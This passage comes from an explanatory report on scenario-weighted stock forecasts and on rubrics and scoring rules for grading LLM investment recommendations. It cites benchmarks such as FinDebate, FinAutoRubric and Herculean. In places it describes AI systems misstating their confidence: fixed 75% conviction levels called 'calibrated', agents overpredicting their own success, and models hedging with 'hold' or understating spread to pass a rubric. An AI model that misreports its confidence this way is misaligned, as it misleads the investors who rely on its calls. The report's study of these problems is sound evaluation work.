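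### Where the weights come from

When scenarios are ranges or events, the forecaster has to estimate the weights. One source is the base rate, or how often something similar happened before. If shares in 18 of 60 comparable suppliers halved after the supplier lost its largest customer, the base rate is 30%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to a little over 40%. Estimating a 30% chance to within two percentage points would take about 2,000 cases, and few companies have that many useful comparisons. Base rates therefore can't normally provide the precision needed in the invented example where a share changed from a hold to a sell when its bear weight moved from 30% to 32%. Old cases can also mislead if the market has changed since.

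Another method is to estimate the probability of each driver's possible outcomes and multiply along the branches of a tree. *Probabilistic Approaches in Valuation* includes an exercise about Sigma Energy, a solar-panel company whose value depends on the oil price and on government subsidies, which have a 40% chance of ending. Damodaran gives growth rates, returns and costs of capital for every combination, which produce the following values.

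| Oil price per barrel | Subsidies continue (60%) | Subsidies end (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above $100 (30%) | $833 million, 18% chance | $556 million, 12% chance |
| $60 to $100 (50%) | $700 million, 30% chance | $500 million, 20% chance |
| Below $60 (20%) | $625 million, 12% chance | $469 million, 8% chance |

The expected value of the six outcomes is $639 million. The forecaster can group them into three scenarios. The bull case is continued subsidies with expensive oil, worth $833 million and weighted at 18%. The base case is continued subsidies with cheaper oil, worth $679 million on average and weighted at 42%. The bear case is the end of subsidies, worth $510 million on average and weighted at 40%. The expected value is still $639 million because each scenario's value is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes in it.

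Multiplying this way assumes that the drivers are independent. A government might be more willing to end solar subsidies when expensive oil makes solar power attractive. If the chance of ending them were 60% with expensive oil, 40% with mid-priced oil and 10% with cheap oil, the overall chance would remain 40%, but the bull case's weight would fall from 18% to 12%. The expected value would drop only slightly, to $632 million. A tree makes the reasoning easy to inspect, but the forecaster has to ask at each branch whether earlier branches change the odds.

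Option prices are a third source of probabilities, but they tend to overstate the chance of a crash. They also imply the same expected return for every share, equal to the interest rate on safe government debt, so a forecaster who takes the whole distribution from them can't use it to justify buying one share over another. Options are more useful for checking the spread. If they imply a range of $60 to $160 and the forecaster's bear and bull cases are $90 and $115, the forecaster should have a good reason for the narrower range.

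The remaining source of probabilities is judgement, which no forecaster can avoid entirely. Damodaran suggests using specialist forecasts for exchange rates, interest rates and economic growth, and knowledge of the industry for competitors' behaviour. He concedes that analysts facing new and unpredictable risks fall back on scenario analysis despite its "slapdash and subjective ways". Judgement is also the easiest source for a language model to imitate, because any three numbers that sum to 100% look considered. It is probably safer for a model to start from a base rate or a tree, then state how far it has moved the weight and why, so that a reader can dispute the adjustment.

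### Counting a risk twice

A forecaster can count the same risk twice, once in the weights and again in the discount rate, the yearly rate used to convert future profits into today's value. Damodaran's chapter values a Venezuelan company that the government might nationalize. The company will earn $10 million next year and must reinvest 15% of that to grow by 3% a year. The discount rate of 12% covers the country's economic risks but not nationalization. If the company stays private, it is worth $8.5 million ÷ (12% − 3%), or $94.4 million. If the government takes it, the owners receive $50 million. With a 25% chance of nationalization, the expected value is $83.3 million.

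Suppose the analyst also raises the discount rate to 14% because of nationalization. The value as a private company falls to $77.3 million and the expected value to $70.5 million, which is 15% too low. The analyst could instead have dropped the nationalization scenario and used a discount rate of 13.2%, which gives about the right answer. But a scenario is clearer, because a reader can see the 25% probability and dispute it.

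Damodaran (2016) writes in a blog post that analysts are tempted to treat the discount rate as a "receptacle for their hopes and fears". They can count good news twice as well as bad, since an analyst may raise the growth forecast for excellent management and then lower the discount rate for the same reason. A cautious base case creates a similar problem. If it already assumes disappointing sales, a bear case about disappointing sales counts part of that risk again. *Damodaran on Valuation* lists "conservative" estimates among the figures some analysts use in place of true expected values.

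A valuation with a bear case still needs a risk-adjusted discount rate, because weighting the outcomes gives their average and investors want extra return for accepting uncertainty around it. If a share looks cheap even at a discount rate raised for risk, rejecting it because the bear case is frightening would count the risk twice. Damodaran points out that some of the spread may not matter to a diversified investor, whose other holdings can offset risks specific to one company. Someone with all their savings in one share has more reason to care about the whole spread, and Damodaran allows that investor to discount at the risk-free rate and then compare the spreads directly.

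The same error can occur with prices twelve months ahead, even if the forecaster never mentions a discount rate. Weights from option prices already include the extra return that investors demand for risk. A forecaster who uses them and also requires an 8% expected return before buying has counted that risk twice, and will reject fairly priced shares.

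## From scenarios to a recommendation with a stated conviction level

A recommendation depends on the required return as well as the expected return. With scenario values of $55, $110 and $150 weighted 25/50/25, the invented share has an expected return of 6.25%, which makes it a buy for someone who requires 5% and a hold for someone who requires 8%. Both requirements are reasonable, so a forecaster who already likes the share and chooses the requirement last can easily argue for 5% and use the arithmetic to justify a decision already made.

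### Setting the threshold first

The threshold therefore has to be set before anyone sees the weights. This prevents anyone from choosing a threshold to fit the weights, but a forecaster who knows the threshold can still adjust the weights to reach a preferred answer. For example, nobody could show that 23% was a worse estimate of the bear case's probability than 25%, but moving those 2 percentage points to the bull case raises the expected value from $106.25 to $108.15, which turns the hold into a buy under the 8% rule.

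It is safer to separate the forecast from the recommendation. A person or a model writes down the prices and weights, and then a colleague or a few lines of code apply a rule that the forecaster has not seen. If a single prompt contains both the rule and the request for weights, the answer should at least include how far the weights would have to move to change the recommendation.

The rule also needs a date and a benchmark. *Industry Analysts Project 21% Increase in S&P 500 Price* (Butters, FactSet, 2026) reports that analysts' price targets in June 2026 implied a 21.2% rise over twelve months in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Anyone who believed those targets could buy an index fund and expect 21%, so a share with an expected return of 11% would be a poor choice even though it passes an 8% test. A forecaster who expected 5% from the index would find the same share attractive.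 Comparing each share with the same forecaster's estimate for the index removes some of the optimism that affects all the estimates equally.

### The same expected return with a different spread

The two shares below both cost $100 and have an expected value of $111.

| | Wide share | Narrow share |
|---|---|---|
| Bear, base and bull prices | $55, $110, $150 | $85, $110, $130 |
| Weights | 20/50/30 | 20/50/30 |
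| Expected return | 11% | 11% |
| Loss in the bear case | 45% | 15% |
| Expected return ÷ spread | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A rule that only sets a minimum return of 8% makes both shares a buy. If the rule also rejects any share that loses more than 30% in its bear case, only the narrow share is a buy. The same happens if the rule requires at least 0.20 of expected return per unit of spread.

The minimum return suits an investor with many holdings. Someone with 2% of their money in the wide share loses 0.9% of the total in its bear case, and can buy less of it if that is too much. The loss limit suits someone who owns only a few shares, but it ignores probability, so a bear price of $55 fails the test whether its probability is 20% or 2%. Return per unit of spread should be used with a minimum return, because a share with a low return can still score well. A share with an expected return of 1% and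 a spread of 3% scores 0.33, better than either share in the table, although a savings account might pay more.

Both rules that take the spread into account also give the forecaster a reason to understate it. Raising the wide-range share's bear case from $55 to $85 and lowering its bull case from $150 to $130 gives it the same scenarios as the narrow-range share. The expected value doesn't change, and the new numbers satisfy both rules. A rubric that includes either rule should also compare the range with the share's past price swings.

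### Three meanings of conviction

A conviction of 70 out of 100 can mean that the call has a 70% chance of being right, that the evidence for it is fairly strong, or that the investor should buy a fairly large amount. These three measures can differ widely for the same share.

The probability that a buy call is right depends on what counts as right. If each scenario stands for a single price, a buyer of the wide share has an 80% chance of a profit, because both the base and bull prices are above $100. If the market rises 12% and a buy has to beat it, the chance of being right is 30%, because the base case returns less than 12%.

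Strength of evidence concerns how much the estimates could reasonably change. Suppose two forecasters both give the bear case a 30% weight and recommend hold, but one relies on the 60 comparable suppliers from the earlier example and the other on 6,000 cases. With 60 cases, the bear weight could reasonably be from 20% to about 40%. If the bull weight absorbs the difference, the expected value could be from $111 to $92, which covers buy, hold and sell. With 6,000 cases, the rate is probably between 29% and 31%, and the recommendation stays at hold throughout that range, so the second forecaster has much better grounds for both the weight and the recommendation.

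A call can also have a high expected return and still be more likely to lose money than to make it. Suppose a drug company's shares cost $100 and have a 60% chance of falling to $70, a 30% chance of reaching $130 and a 10% chance of reaching $400. Their expected value is $121, which makes them a clear buy even though the buyer will probably lose money. The case for buying depends on the $400 outcome. If its true probability is 5% and the bear case absorbs the rest, the expected return drops from 21% to 4.5%. Conversely, a $100 share with a 90% chance of reaching $105 and a 10% chance of falling to $40 has an expected value of $98.50, so it should be a sell even though a buyer would probably make a profit.

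### How much to buy

The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives a position size. It finds the fraction of an investor's money that would make their wealth grow fastest if they could repeat the same bet many times. Gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next, so the method maximizes the average logarithm of wealth. For the wide share, with a fraction *f* in the share and the rest in cash that earns nothing, that average is:

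0.20 × ln(1 − 0.45*f*) + 0.50 × ln(1 + 0.10*f*) + 0.30 × ln(1 + 0.50*f*)

The slope of this expression is zero at the maximum, which gives 0.0225*f*² + 0.104*f* − 0.11 = 0. The positive solution is *f* = 0.887. The investor should therefore put 89% of their money into one company's shares, and would lose 40% of their total money in the bear case.

Few people would follow that advice, and the next table shows a good reason not to. It applies the same calculation to the three sets of weights from the start of the report.

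| Weights | Expected return | Kelly position |
|---|---|---|
| 30/50/20 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 25/50/25 | 6.25% | 52% |
| 20/50/30 | 11% | 89% |

Shifting 10 points between bear and bull changes the position almost sevenfold, and a shift that size is well within the uncertainty from 60 cases. If an investor sizes the position from the last row but the first row is true, their money shrinks by about 3.6% a year in the long run, even though the share has a positive expected return.

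Investors who use the formula therefore often take half the position it recommends, or less. For the wide share, half the Kelly position gives long-run growth of 3.8% a year instead of 5.2% if the weights are right, and a loss of only about 0.5% a year if the first row is true instead. Halving the position reduces growth by about a quarter but greatly reduces the loss from a bad estimate.

The Kelly formula also treats the three scenarios as the only possible outcomes. If borrowing is free, it gives a position in the narrow share worth four times the investor's capital, with the rest borrowed. A fall to $75, which is not among the three prices, would then lose the investor all of that capital.

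The drug company's Kelly position is about 45%, half that of the wide share, although its expected return is nearly twice as high. A single conviction score cannot convey all of this, so an answer should give the probability that the call proves right, define "right", and describe the evidence separately. It can leave out the position size if the investor's other holdings are unknown.

### Conviction scores in AI systems

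The trading system in *Toward Expert Investment Teams* scores shares on a scale where 100 is a strong buy, 50 is neutral and 0 is a strong recommendation to bet against the share. The scale combines direction and conviction, so 0 and 100 represent equally strong views. Every month from September 2023 to November 2025, the system ranked 100 large Japanese companies by score. It bought those at the top and bet against an equal number at the bottom, with the same amount of money in each. A share that scored 95 therefore received no more money than one that only just made the list. The system could also trade a share that scored 50, because it selected shares only by rank.

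The paper evaluates these portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary. A combination of six versions of the system returned 13.7% a year before trading costs, so the ranking may well have contained useful information. But the tests do not show whether shares with a score of 90 did better than those with a score of 70. The portfolio of the 10 most extreme shares had a lower Sharpe ratio than the portfolio of 50 (0.54 against 0.90). This might be because extreme scores meant little, but smaller portfolios are also less diversified, which lowers the ratio even if the scores are good.

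*FinDebate* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the conviction level hardly depends on the company. Five AI agents analyse a company's earnings call, and another combines their work into a report with recommendations for the next day, week and month. That agent's prompt already contains the conviction levels, which are between 70% and 80% for one day and 75% for one week and one month.

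Three more agents then debate the report. The Skeptic's prompt tells it to look for risks but to "PRESERVE all existing timeframe recommendations and conviction levels". The Leader must make the final version as persuasive as possible. If the debate changes the core of the report, the software reverts to the original. The Skeptic can therefore add a paragraph about a serious risk, but the 75% stays the same.

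Cai and colleagues kept the recommendation fixed to stop long reports from drifting away from their original argument during revision. But readers cannot use a number that is the same for every company to tell strong calls from weak ones.

The experiments do not test the paper summary's description of the confidence levels as "calibrated". In one, GPT-4o rated 15 reports for qualities such as readability and factual accuracy, and the full system raised the average score by about 0.6 on a four-point scale. In another, experts read the reports and decided whether to bet on a rise or a fall, and the researchers measured how often those decisions were right. Neither compared the stated 75% with how often the reports' own recommendations succeeded. Cai and colleagues list confidence that adjusts to circumstances as future work.

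Neither system provides evidence that its conviction numbers match actual results. The research agents that predicted a 69% success rate achieved only 48%, which is a reason to expect that checking these two systems would also reveal a gap.

### When "hold" is a commitment

A hold commits the forecaster to something if the answer explains what would change the call and what result would prove it wrong. Take the share with weights of 30/50/20 and an expected value of $101.50. Under the rule that requires 8% for a buy and sells below 0%, the forecaster can add:

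> If nothing else changed, I would buy below about $94 and sell above $101.50. I would also reconsider if the largest customer renewed its contract, because the 30% bear case depends on losing it.

Anyone can check this explanation later. If the customer renews and the forecaster still says "hold" without lowering the bear weight or giving a new reason, the explanation was empty. A similar-sounding hedge, such as "Hold, as risks and opportunities appear balanced", can't be checked this way, because the forecaster could repeat it after a renewal or a cancellation, and at a price of $60 or $140.

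It is harder to say which share price would prove a hold wrong. Haque and colleagues penalize a hold when the share moves more than 5% relative to the market. That rule suits a forecaster who expects little movement, but not this one, whose three scenarios all have the share moving by at least 10%. The hold here means that the possible gains and losses, weighted by probability, roughly cancel out. One outcome cannot refute that, but the average over many such calls can. If the shares in a hundred of these holds gained an average of 15%, the forecaster was missing good purchases.

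"No edge" is a narrower statement than "hold" and means only that the forecaster has no reason to think the market price is wrong. The forecaster can make it a commitment by stating the assumption the price seems to reflect, such as 8% annual sales growth, and naming the evidence that would justify a different one. Giving this answer for every company would still be uninformative, so a grader also needs to check how often a model gives it.

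### How brokers account for their ratings

American brokerage firms already have to publish that kind of count. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule from the industry's self-regulatory body, requires every report with a rating to disclose what percentage of all the firm's rated shares are buys, holds and sells. The report must also disclose what percentage of the companies in each group were recent investment banking clients, so readers can see whether clients get better ratings.

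Each report must define the firm's ratings, including the time horizon and any benchmark. The definitions must match the ratings' "plain meaning", so a firm could not define "hold" as a share it expects to collapse. If the firm has had a rating or price target on a share for at least a year, the report must include a graph of up to three years of the share price, marked with each change of rating or target. A firm that stops covering a company must normally publish a final report and rating, so it cannot quietly drop a poor call.

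The rule also requires the committee that reviews analysts' pay to consider how their recommended shares performed, and it bars analysts from trading against their own published recommendations except in financial hardship. It does not require probabilities, though, and readers have to work out from a graph of past ratings how good the analyst was. The rule may change, because FINRA held a roundtable in January 2026 on streamlining its research rules and is still gathering views.

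Sell ratings are still rare despite disclosure. Of 12,840 analyst ratings on S&P 500 companies in June 2026, 59.4% were buys, 35.7% were holds and 4.9% were sells, according to *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (Butters, 2026). The five-year average for sells was 5.6%. Even in consumer staples, the sector analysts liked least, only 9% of ratings were sells.

Twelve buys for every sell is hard to believe if the ratings are supposed to compare shares with the index, since many of its members must do worse than it does. Analysts probably write "hold" in some cases when they mean "sell". A language model may have learned from thousands of such reports to rate disappointing companies "hold" too. A rubric should therefore define the three ratings numerically, and whoever runs it should publish the percentages of buys, holds and sells that the model issues.

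Nobody seems to publish comparable figures for how often models hedge. *ANALYSISBANK* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured a related quantity in reports that four models wrote on earnings calls. With a plain prompt, only 3.7% to 15.7% of the claims, depending on the model, went beyond what a careful reader would get from the call. These figures don't measure hedging, because restating a company's revenue is not hedging and an original insight can come without a recommendation. To measure hedging directly, researchers could ask a model about a few hundred stocks and count the answers that name neither a price nor an event that would change the advice.

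## Writing the rubric and grading it before the outcome is known

A grader can check much of a three-scenario call on the day a model writes it. The rubric needs code to check the arithmetic and a judge to read the reasons for the weights. Without reading them, the judge can't tell whether a 30% probability for the bear case is a considered estimate or just a number that makes the total come to 100%.

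### A 100-point rubric

The invented rubric below keeps the earlier decision rule, which is to buy if the expected return is 8% or more and sell if it is below 0%.

| Criterion | Points | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast date and three prices | 5 | Code |
| Three weights that sum to 100% | 5 | Code |
| An expected value and return that match the prices and weights | 10 | Code |
| The recommendation that the rule gives | 15 | Code |
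| A reason specific to the company for every weight | 20 | Judge |
| A different cause behind each scenario | 10 | Judge |
| A way to tell later which scenario occurred | 5 | Judge |
| Facts that match the cited sources | 10 | Judge, with the sources |
| The strongest case against the recommendation | 5 | Judge |
| An observable development, with a date, that would invalidate the call | 10 | Judge |
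| A conviction level, given as the probability of a named result | 5 | Judge |

Code can check the first four rows only if the answer puts its date, prices, weights, expected value and recommendation in fixed fields. The code should work out the correct recommendation from the prices and weights rather than from the expected value in the answer, because a model could misstate that value and then apply the rule correctly to it.

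The judge's rows need tests that two readers would apply the same way. To test whether a reason is specific to the company, the judge can replace the company's name with a competitor's and fail the reason if it reads just as well. "Slow, medium and fast growth" fails the row on causes unless the answer explains what would make growth slow or fast. "If fundamentals deteriorate" fails the row on invalidating developments because nobody could agree on the day it happened.

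If a model finds no edge, it can base its range on option prices or past price swings. The judge can then accept a checkable account of the assumptions built into the share price instead of a reason for each weight.

### Two graded answers

Two models receive the same question about an industrial supplier whose shares cost $100. One fills in a template:

> I rate the stock a buy, with a conviction of 75 out of 100. All prices are for twelve months from today. The bear case is $80 (25%, reflecting macroeconomic uncertainty), with weaker demand and lower margins. The base case is $110 (50%, the most likely path), with growth close to the 9% the annual report gives for last year. The bull case is $140 (25%, reflecting upside potential), with stronger demand and higher margins. The expected value is $110, a return of 10%. The main risk is increased competition. I would revisit the call if fundamentals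 deteriorated.

The other has done some research:

> The stock is a hold. All prices are for twelve months from today. In the bear case (30%, $55), the largest customer, which provides 38% of sales according to the annual report, lets its contract lapse on March 31. Customers let 12 of the industry's last 40 contracts of this size lapse. In the bull case (20%, $150), the customer renews and the new pump reaches its sales target. Two of the company's last seven products reached theirs, so the probability is 70% × 2/7, or 20%. In the base case (50%, $110), the customer renews but the pump misses its target. The expected value is $101.50, a return of 1.5%. The best argument for buying is that the customer has just paid for new tooling at the company's plant, which it would be unlikely to do if it planned to leave. At today's price, a renewal by March 31 would make the stock a buy, and a lapse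 would make it a sell.

Suppose the grader first uses presence criteria, which give a row's full points if the answer contains the element at all. Any reason next to a weight then earns full points, and any condition for revisiting the call counts as an invalidating development.

| | Template | Researched answer |
|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria only | 100 | 95 |
| Full rubric | 45 | 95 |

The template scores higher under presence criteria because the researched answer has no conviction level. Under the full rubric, the template gets all 35 points from the code, since its arithmetic is correct and 10% is a buy, and another 10 because the annual report does give growth of 9%. It gets nothing for the other rows. "Macroeconomic uncertainty" could explain a 25% weight for almost any company, and the bear and bull cases make the same claims about demand and margins with the direction reversed.

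Even 45 points is too high a score for an answer that a model could write without looking at the company. One remedy is to require an answer to pass all four code rows before it gets any score, and to grade only the other 65 points. The template then gets 10 out of 65, or 15%, and the researched answer gets 60 out of 65, or 92%. This is reasonably safe for rows that code checks, because the code applies the same arithmetic every time. If a row graded by a judge were also required, a good answer would get zero whenever the judge wrongly failed it on that row.

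### Turning expert guidance into criteria

Writing a rubric like this for every question takes a lot of expert time. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once and models write the individual rubrics. The guidance includes ten principles, one of which requires an answer to cover material uncertainty and the strongest alternative view when they affect the judgment. Models sorted questions from financial analysts into types and used the principles to write criteria for each type. Experts then screened the types and removed duplicates, leaving 200 types with 1,224 criteria.

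When a new question arrives, a model matches it to one of the types, or writes fresh criteria from the principles if none fits. It then researches the correct values, using only sources from before a cutoff date. A reviewer model from a different company reopens every source and repeats every calculation. Code divides 100 points among the parts of the question and rejects any rubric that breaks the rules, for example by giving half the points or fewer to the results the user asked for. If a rubric keeps failing, a person steps in.

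One question required calculating the average share of capital spending that the restaurant company Texas Roadhouse had devoted to its Bubba's 33 brand over five quarters. The first draft of the rubric gave all 100 points for the final answer, 11.8%. The reviewer objected that an answer with the right method and one arithmetic slip would score zero. The final version gave 60 points for the percentage, 20 for using the right quarters and averaging method, and 20 for working out one quarter that the company had not reported separately.

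Of the examples Lee and colleagues print in full, a report on a company's debt, graded on eleven criteria, is the closest to an investment call. One criterion requires the writer to commit to a supported conclusion and explain what it means relative to the market price or another baseline. Another requires the main risks, a concrete case against the conclusion, and observable developments that would invalidate it. The invented rubric above puts these last requirements in separate rows, so an answer with a good counter-case but no invalidating development still gets some credit.

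Lee and colleagues compared these rubrics with experts' own by scoring the same eight answers to each question under both. The Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.62, 0.51 and 0.68 on three finance benchmarks. If there were no ties, the two rubrics would put roughly 75% to 84% of pairs of answers in the same order. The method clearly beat most simpler ways of generating rubrics on one benchmark and was about level with the best of them on the other two.

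The scores themselves matched less well. An answer's score under the generated rubric differed from its score under the expert's by 19 to 22 points on average. An answer with 70 points under one rubric could easily have 50 or 90 under the other, so these rubrics are better for comparing answers than for setting a pass mark.

The expert rubrics had flaws too. For a question about the debt of the shopping company QVC, one calculated annual earnings of $888 million but then divided by $880 million in two later rows, so no answer could get full marks. Rubric writers can catch this kind of error by writing an ideal answer and grading it against the rubric.

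In a blind comparison, three in-house analysts preferred the generated rubrics in 107 of 135 judgments and the experts' in 21, with 7 ties. They disagreed about what makes a rubric good, so whoever writes one has to choose between their views. One complained that a flat list of steps can give half the points to a useless answer that stops halfway, which is also a fair objection to the template's 45 points. Another wanted credit for every step, so that an answer with one mistake could still earn points for the rest.

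One analyst also objected to a 1% tolerance on some calculated values. That would be far too wide here, because an expected value of $99.60 makes the $100 share a sell, and the tolerance would accept an answer of $100.50, which makes it a hold. The code should accept only rounding differences.

### What high marks for judgment mean

Lee and colleagues also used their rubrics to test six models on 100 questions. All six did best on the judgment criteria, which accept any well-supported conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, earned 86.5% of the judgment points and 68.6% of the factual points. GLM-5.3, the weakest, earned 66.6% and 46.8%.

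Of the 100 questions, 81 had judgment criteria and 93 had factual ones, so part of the gap between the averages may come from the different sets of questions. GLM-5.3 still missed a third of the judgment points, and the best and worst models were about 20 points apart on judgment criteria, almost as far as on factual ones. Each judgment criterion assigns a little under half its points to the main conclusion and the rest to the evidence and reasoning. The rubric also lists factual errors that disqualify an answer.

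The results suggest that current models are good at building a case that a judge will accept. They don't show that the models' investment judgment is better than their command of the facts, because a judgment criterion may have several right answers while a factual one usually has only one, and nobody waited to see which conclusion proved correct.

The choice of past cases can change the researched answer about the supplier. Suppose another analyst counts only customers that had recently paid for tooling, and finds that 5 out of 25 let their contracts lapse. The analyst also includes a successful product from a business that the supplier bought, which makes three successes out of eight. The chance of a lapse is now 20%, and the chance of the bull case is 80% × 3/8, or 30%. That leaves 50% for the base case, so the expected value is $111 and the share is a buy.

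Both choices are defensible. If this answer had the same prices and explanations and also left out a conviction level, it would score 95 as well. The rubric would then give the same high grade to a hold and a buy on the same share on the same day.

### Criteria that every answer meets

A criterion is of little use for comparing answers if judges can't agree on it or if every answer meets it. Luan and colleagues tested for both problems. They collected ten AI-written reports on each of 104 questions from users of a financial research service, and had models turn the reports into 14,450 candidate criteria. They kept a criterion only if three LLM judges agreed on all ten reports, which left 3,687 criteria, or 25.5%.

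That figure understates the judges' reliability. In a separate sample, the three judges were unanimous on about 85% of individual verdicts. If disagreements occurred at random, only about 19% of criteria would have none across ten reports. Most of the losses could therefore come from the strictness of the test.

The researchers then removed 1,087 criteria that did not distinguish between the reports, since every report met 1,056 of them and no report met the other 31. Without further constraints, models evidently write many criteria that are too easy. Removing all 1,087 did not change the ranking of the ten products, but it widened the gap between the best and worst pass rates from 26 to 36 percentage points.

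The rows for three prices and for weights that sum to 100% would probably also do little to show which of two answers is better, because nearly every competent model will supply both once a prompt asks for them. They are still worth checking, since a call without weights has no expected value. This is another reason to treat them as entry conditions.

Luan and colleagues derived all their criteria from reports that models had already written. If none of the ten reports on a share included what would invalidate its advice, the models writing the criteria would have been unlikely to include a criterion for it. For the investment format, it is safer to start from what a reader needs, as the experts' principles do, and then use the two filters to find vague or uninformative rows.

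### Consistency between the evidence and the rating

Code can check whether a recommendation follows from the weights, but not whether the weights follow from the evidence. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to grade a similar link in *Herculean*. They had AI agents write weekly reports on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia, each ending in one of five ratings from "strong buy" to "strong sell". The instructions required a thesis, risks and an outlook with scenarios, but did not ask for probabilities.

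The grading covered accuracy, faithfulness to the evidence, and reasoning. The reasoning score measured whether the evidence, thesis, rating, risks and outlook were consistent. A report that described falling sales and a worsening outlook but rated the share a strong buy should lose reasoning points, even if all its facts were correct.

For each share and week, a model compared two reference reports by other models and wrote yes-or-no criteria based on them. Its instructions did not allow subjective questions, such as whether a report was clear, or the same criterion in both positive and negative form. The judge, Grok 4.7, then checked each report against an average of about 42 criteria.

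A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, regraded 1,391 of the reports. The two judges agreed on 93.0% of 58,374 individual verdicts. Gemini was more lenient by an average of 0.6 points out of 10, but both ranked the 30 combinations of agent software and model in nearly the same order.

The second judge helped check how much the scores depended on which model judged, but both judges used the same criteria, which no person had checked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that both judges may have given fluent writing higher scores and missed subtle errors in reasoning. If both reference reports rated a share a buy, some criteria may also reflect that view, and a well-argued sell could lose points for disagreeing.

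### Firm advice without promises

A rubric that rewards advisers for committing to a view should not also reward them for promising returns. In *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), AI advisers talked to simulated investors about Chinese funds, using real fund prices from 2021 to 2026. A judge checked every conversation for guaranteed returns, understated risks, invented facts and pressure to trade. An adviser that failed this check in even one conversation received a total score of zero.

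In one worked example, an anxious investor has 90% of their money in a single high-risk fund that is losing value. The adviser guarantees that the investor will "definitely recover" and urges them to put in all their remaining cash. The conversation scores zero for compliance, accuracy and personalization.

In another example, the adviser tells a cautious investor to cut their fund holdings from 65% to 40% of their money over two days, and then to 30% if losses reach 5% or the market falls two days in a row. The conversation gets full marks even though the advice is firm, so the check evidently penalizes guarantees and pressure rather than conviction. The advice also includes the kind of observable trigger that the invented rubric requires.

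CNFinBench, another benchmark for financial language models, mentions an authoritative tone in its scoring, but a criterion that rewarded tone would suit this format poorly. The template sounds more confident than the researched answer because it says "buy" and gives a conviction of 75 out of 100, but it is much less clear about what could go wrong. A rubric can judge firmness by the recommendation, the odds and the conditions for changing the call, and ignore how forceful the sentences are. It should fail "The share will reach $150" and pass "I give this a 20% chance".

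In the published comparison, all eight advisers passed the compliance check, so it did not affect their ranking. It may still be worth having as a safeguard, but giving an adviser zero for one failure in many conversations requires a very accurate judge. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of acceptable conversations, an adviser whose 200 conversations were all acceptable would have only a 13% chance of passing.

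### How far the judges agree

The next table compares judges' agreement in these studies. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Gong and colleagues used a version for graded scales that counts large disagreements more heavily, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Study | Who judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
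| Luan and colleagues | An LLM judge and an analyst | 84.8% | 0.69 |
| Luan and colleagues | Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.62 |
| Peng and colleagues | Two LLM judges | 93.0% | 0.73 |
| Gong and colleagues, accuracy of advice | An LLM judge and experts | – | 0.77 |
| Gong and colleagues, accuracy of advice | Experts with one another | – | 0.97 |

Luan and colleagues' judges agreed with experienced analysts slightly more often than the analysts agreed with one another. Still, the analysts disagreed on almost a fifth of the verdicts. Some of the criteria were probably vague, a problem that a better judge could not have fixed.

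The experts in the study of financial advisers almost never disagreed with each other, so the gap between them and the judge looks more like the judge's error. On the compliance check, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.80, compared with 0.98 among the experts. The judge was GPT-4o, already an old model, and a current one might do better.

When Luan and colleagues ran one judge three times on the same reports, at least one verdict changed on 10.0% of the criteria about insight, compared with 6.9% of those about following instructions. The row worth the most points in the invented rubric, for company-specific reasons, is probably closer to insight, and a single changed verdict there moves the total by 20 points. Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict would help, as would grading the reason for each weight separately.

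None of these figures show how well the judges would grade a model trained to maximize their scores. Lee and colleagues did not test their rubrics as training rewards, and the other studies in the table graded existing systems without training them further.

### What a grade can and cannot establish

A high grade under the full rubric is good evidence that the recommendation follows from the numbers, that someone could trace the reasons to real facts about the company, and that a later event could count against the call. The template shows that an answer can look complete and lack most of these qualities. Even a high grade doesn't show that events given a 30% probability will happen about 30% of the time.

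The available results suggest that reports with high grades are not reliably better at picking shares. After controlling for the share, the agent software and the model, Peng and colleagues found no reliable link between a report's quality score and the return from following its rating. The combination of software and model with the best reports averaged 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but following its ratings in early 2026 lost an average of 2.6% across the four shares, though buying and holding them would have lost 13.5%.

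A later test in August and September 2026 used prices from after the models' release, so the models could not have memorized them. One combination's reports averaged 8.7 out of 10 and another's averaged 4.1, partly because a missing report counts as zero. Following either combination's ratings returned about 0.2% on average. The large difference in grades did not guarantee a difference in returns, though two months and four shares are far too little to show that quality never matters.

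Gong and colleagues found something similar with simulated investors. The model DeepSeek V4 scored 81 out of 100 for the accuracy and personalization of its advice, while a simple program that applied fixed rules to each investor's profile scored 56. On investment results, which combined returns and the size of losses, the model scored 64.1 and the program 64.9. The model's more accurate and personalized advice brought no visible financial benefit in the simulation, though real investors might respond differently.

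The hold with a 30% bear case and the buy with a 20% bear case are each worth 95 points, but their odds cannot both be right. The customer's renewal decision won't show which forecast was better, because renewal was the more likely result under both. To find out, a grader needs many such forecasts, their outcomes, and a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for stating the odds they believe.

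## Scoring the forecast once the share price is known

Suppose the $100 share from the earlier examples ends the year at $70. A good score should show how much better the forecaster who gave the bear case 30% did than those who gave it 25% or 20%. It should also give forecasters no reason to state odds they don't believe. Statisticians call a formula with that second property a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the use of these rules in meteorology, economics and psychology to the 1970s.

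*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the usual definition of a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is strictly proper. For a single event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* has an expected score of:

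*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can change only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Stating 25% while believing 30% adds 0.0025 to the expected score, and stating 50% adds 0.04.

### Why "was the recommendation right?" is a poor score

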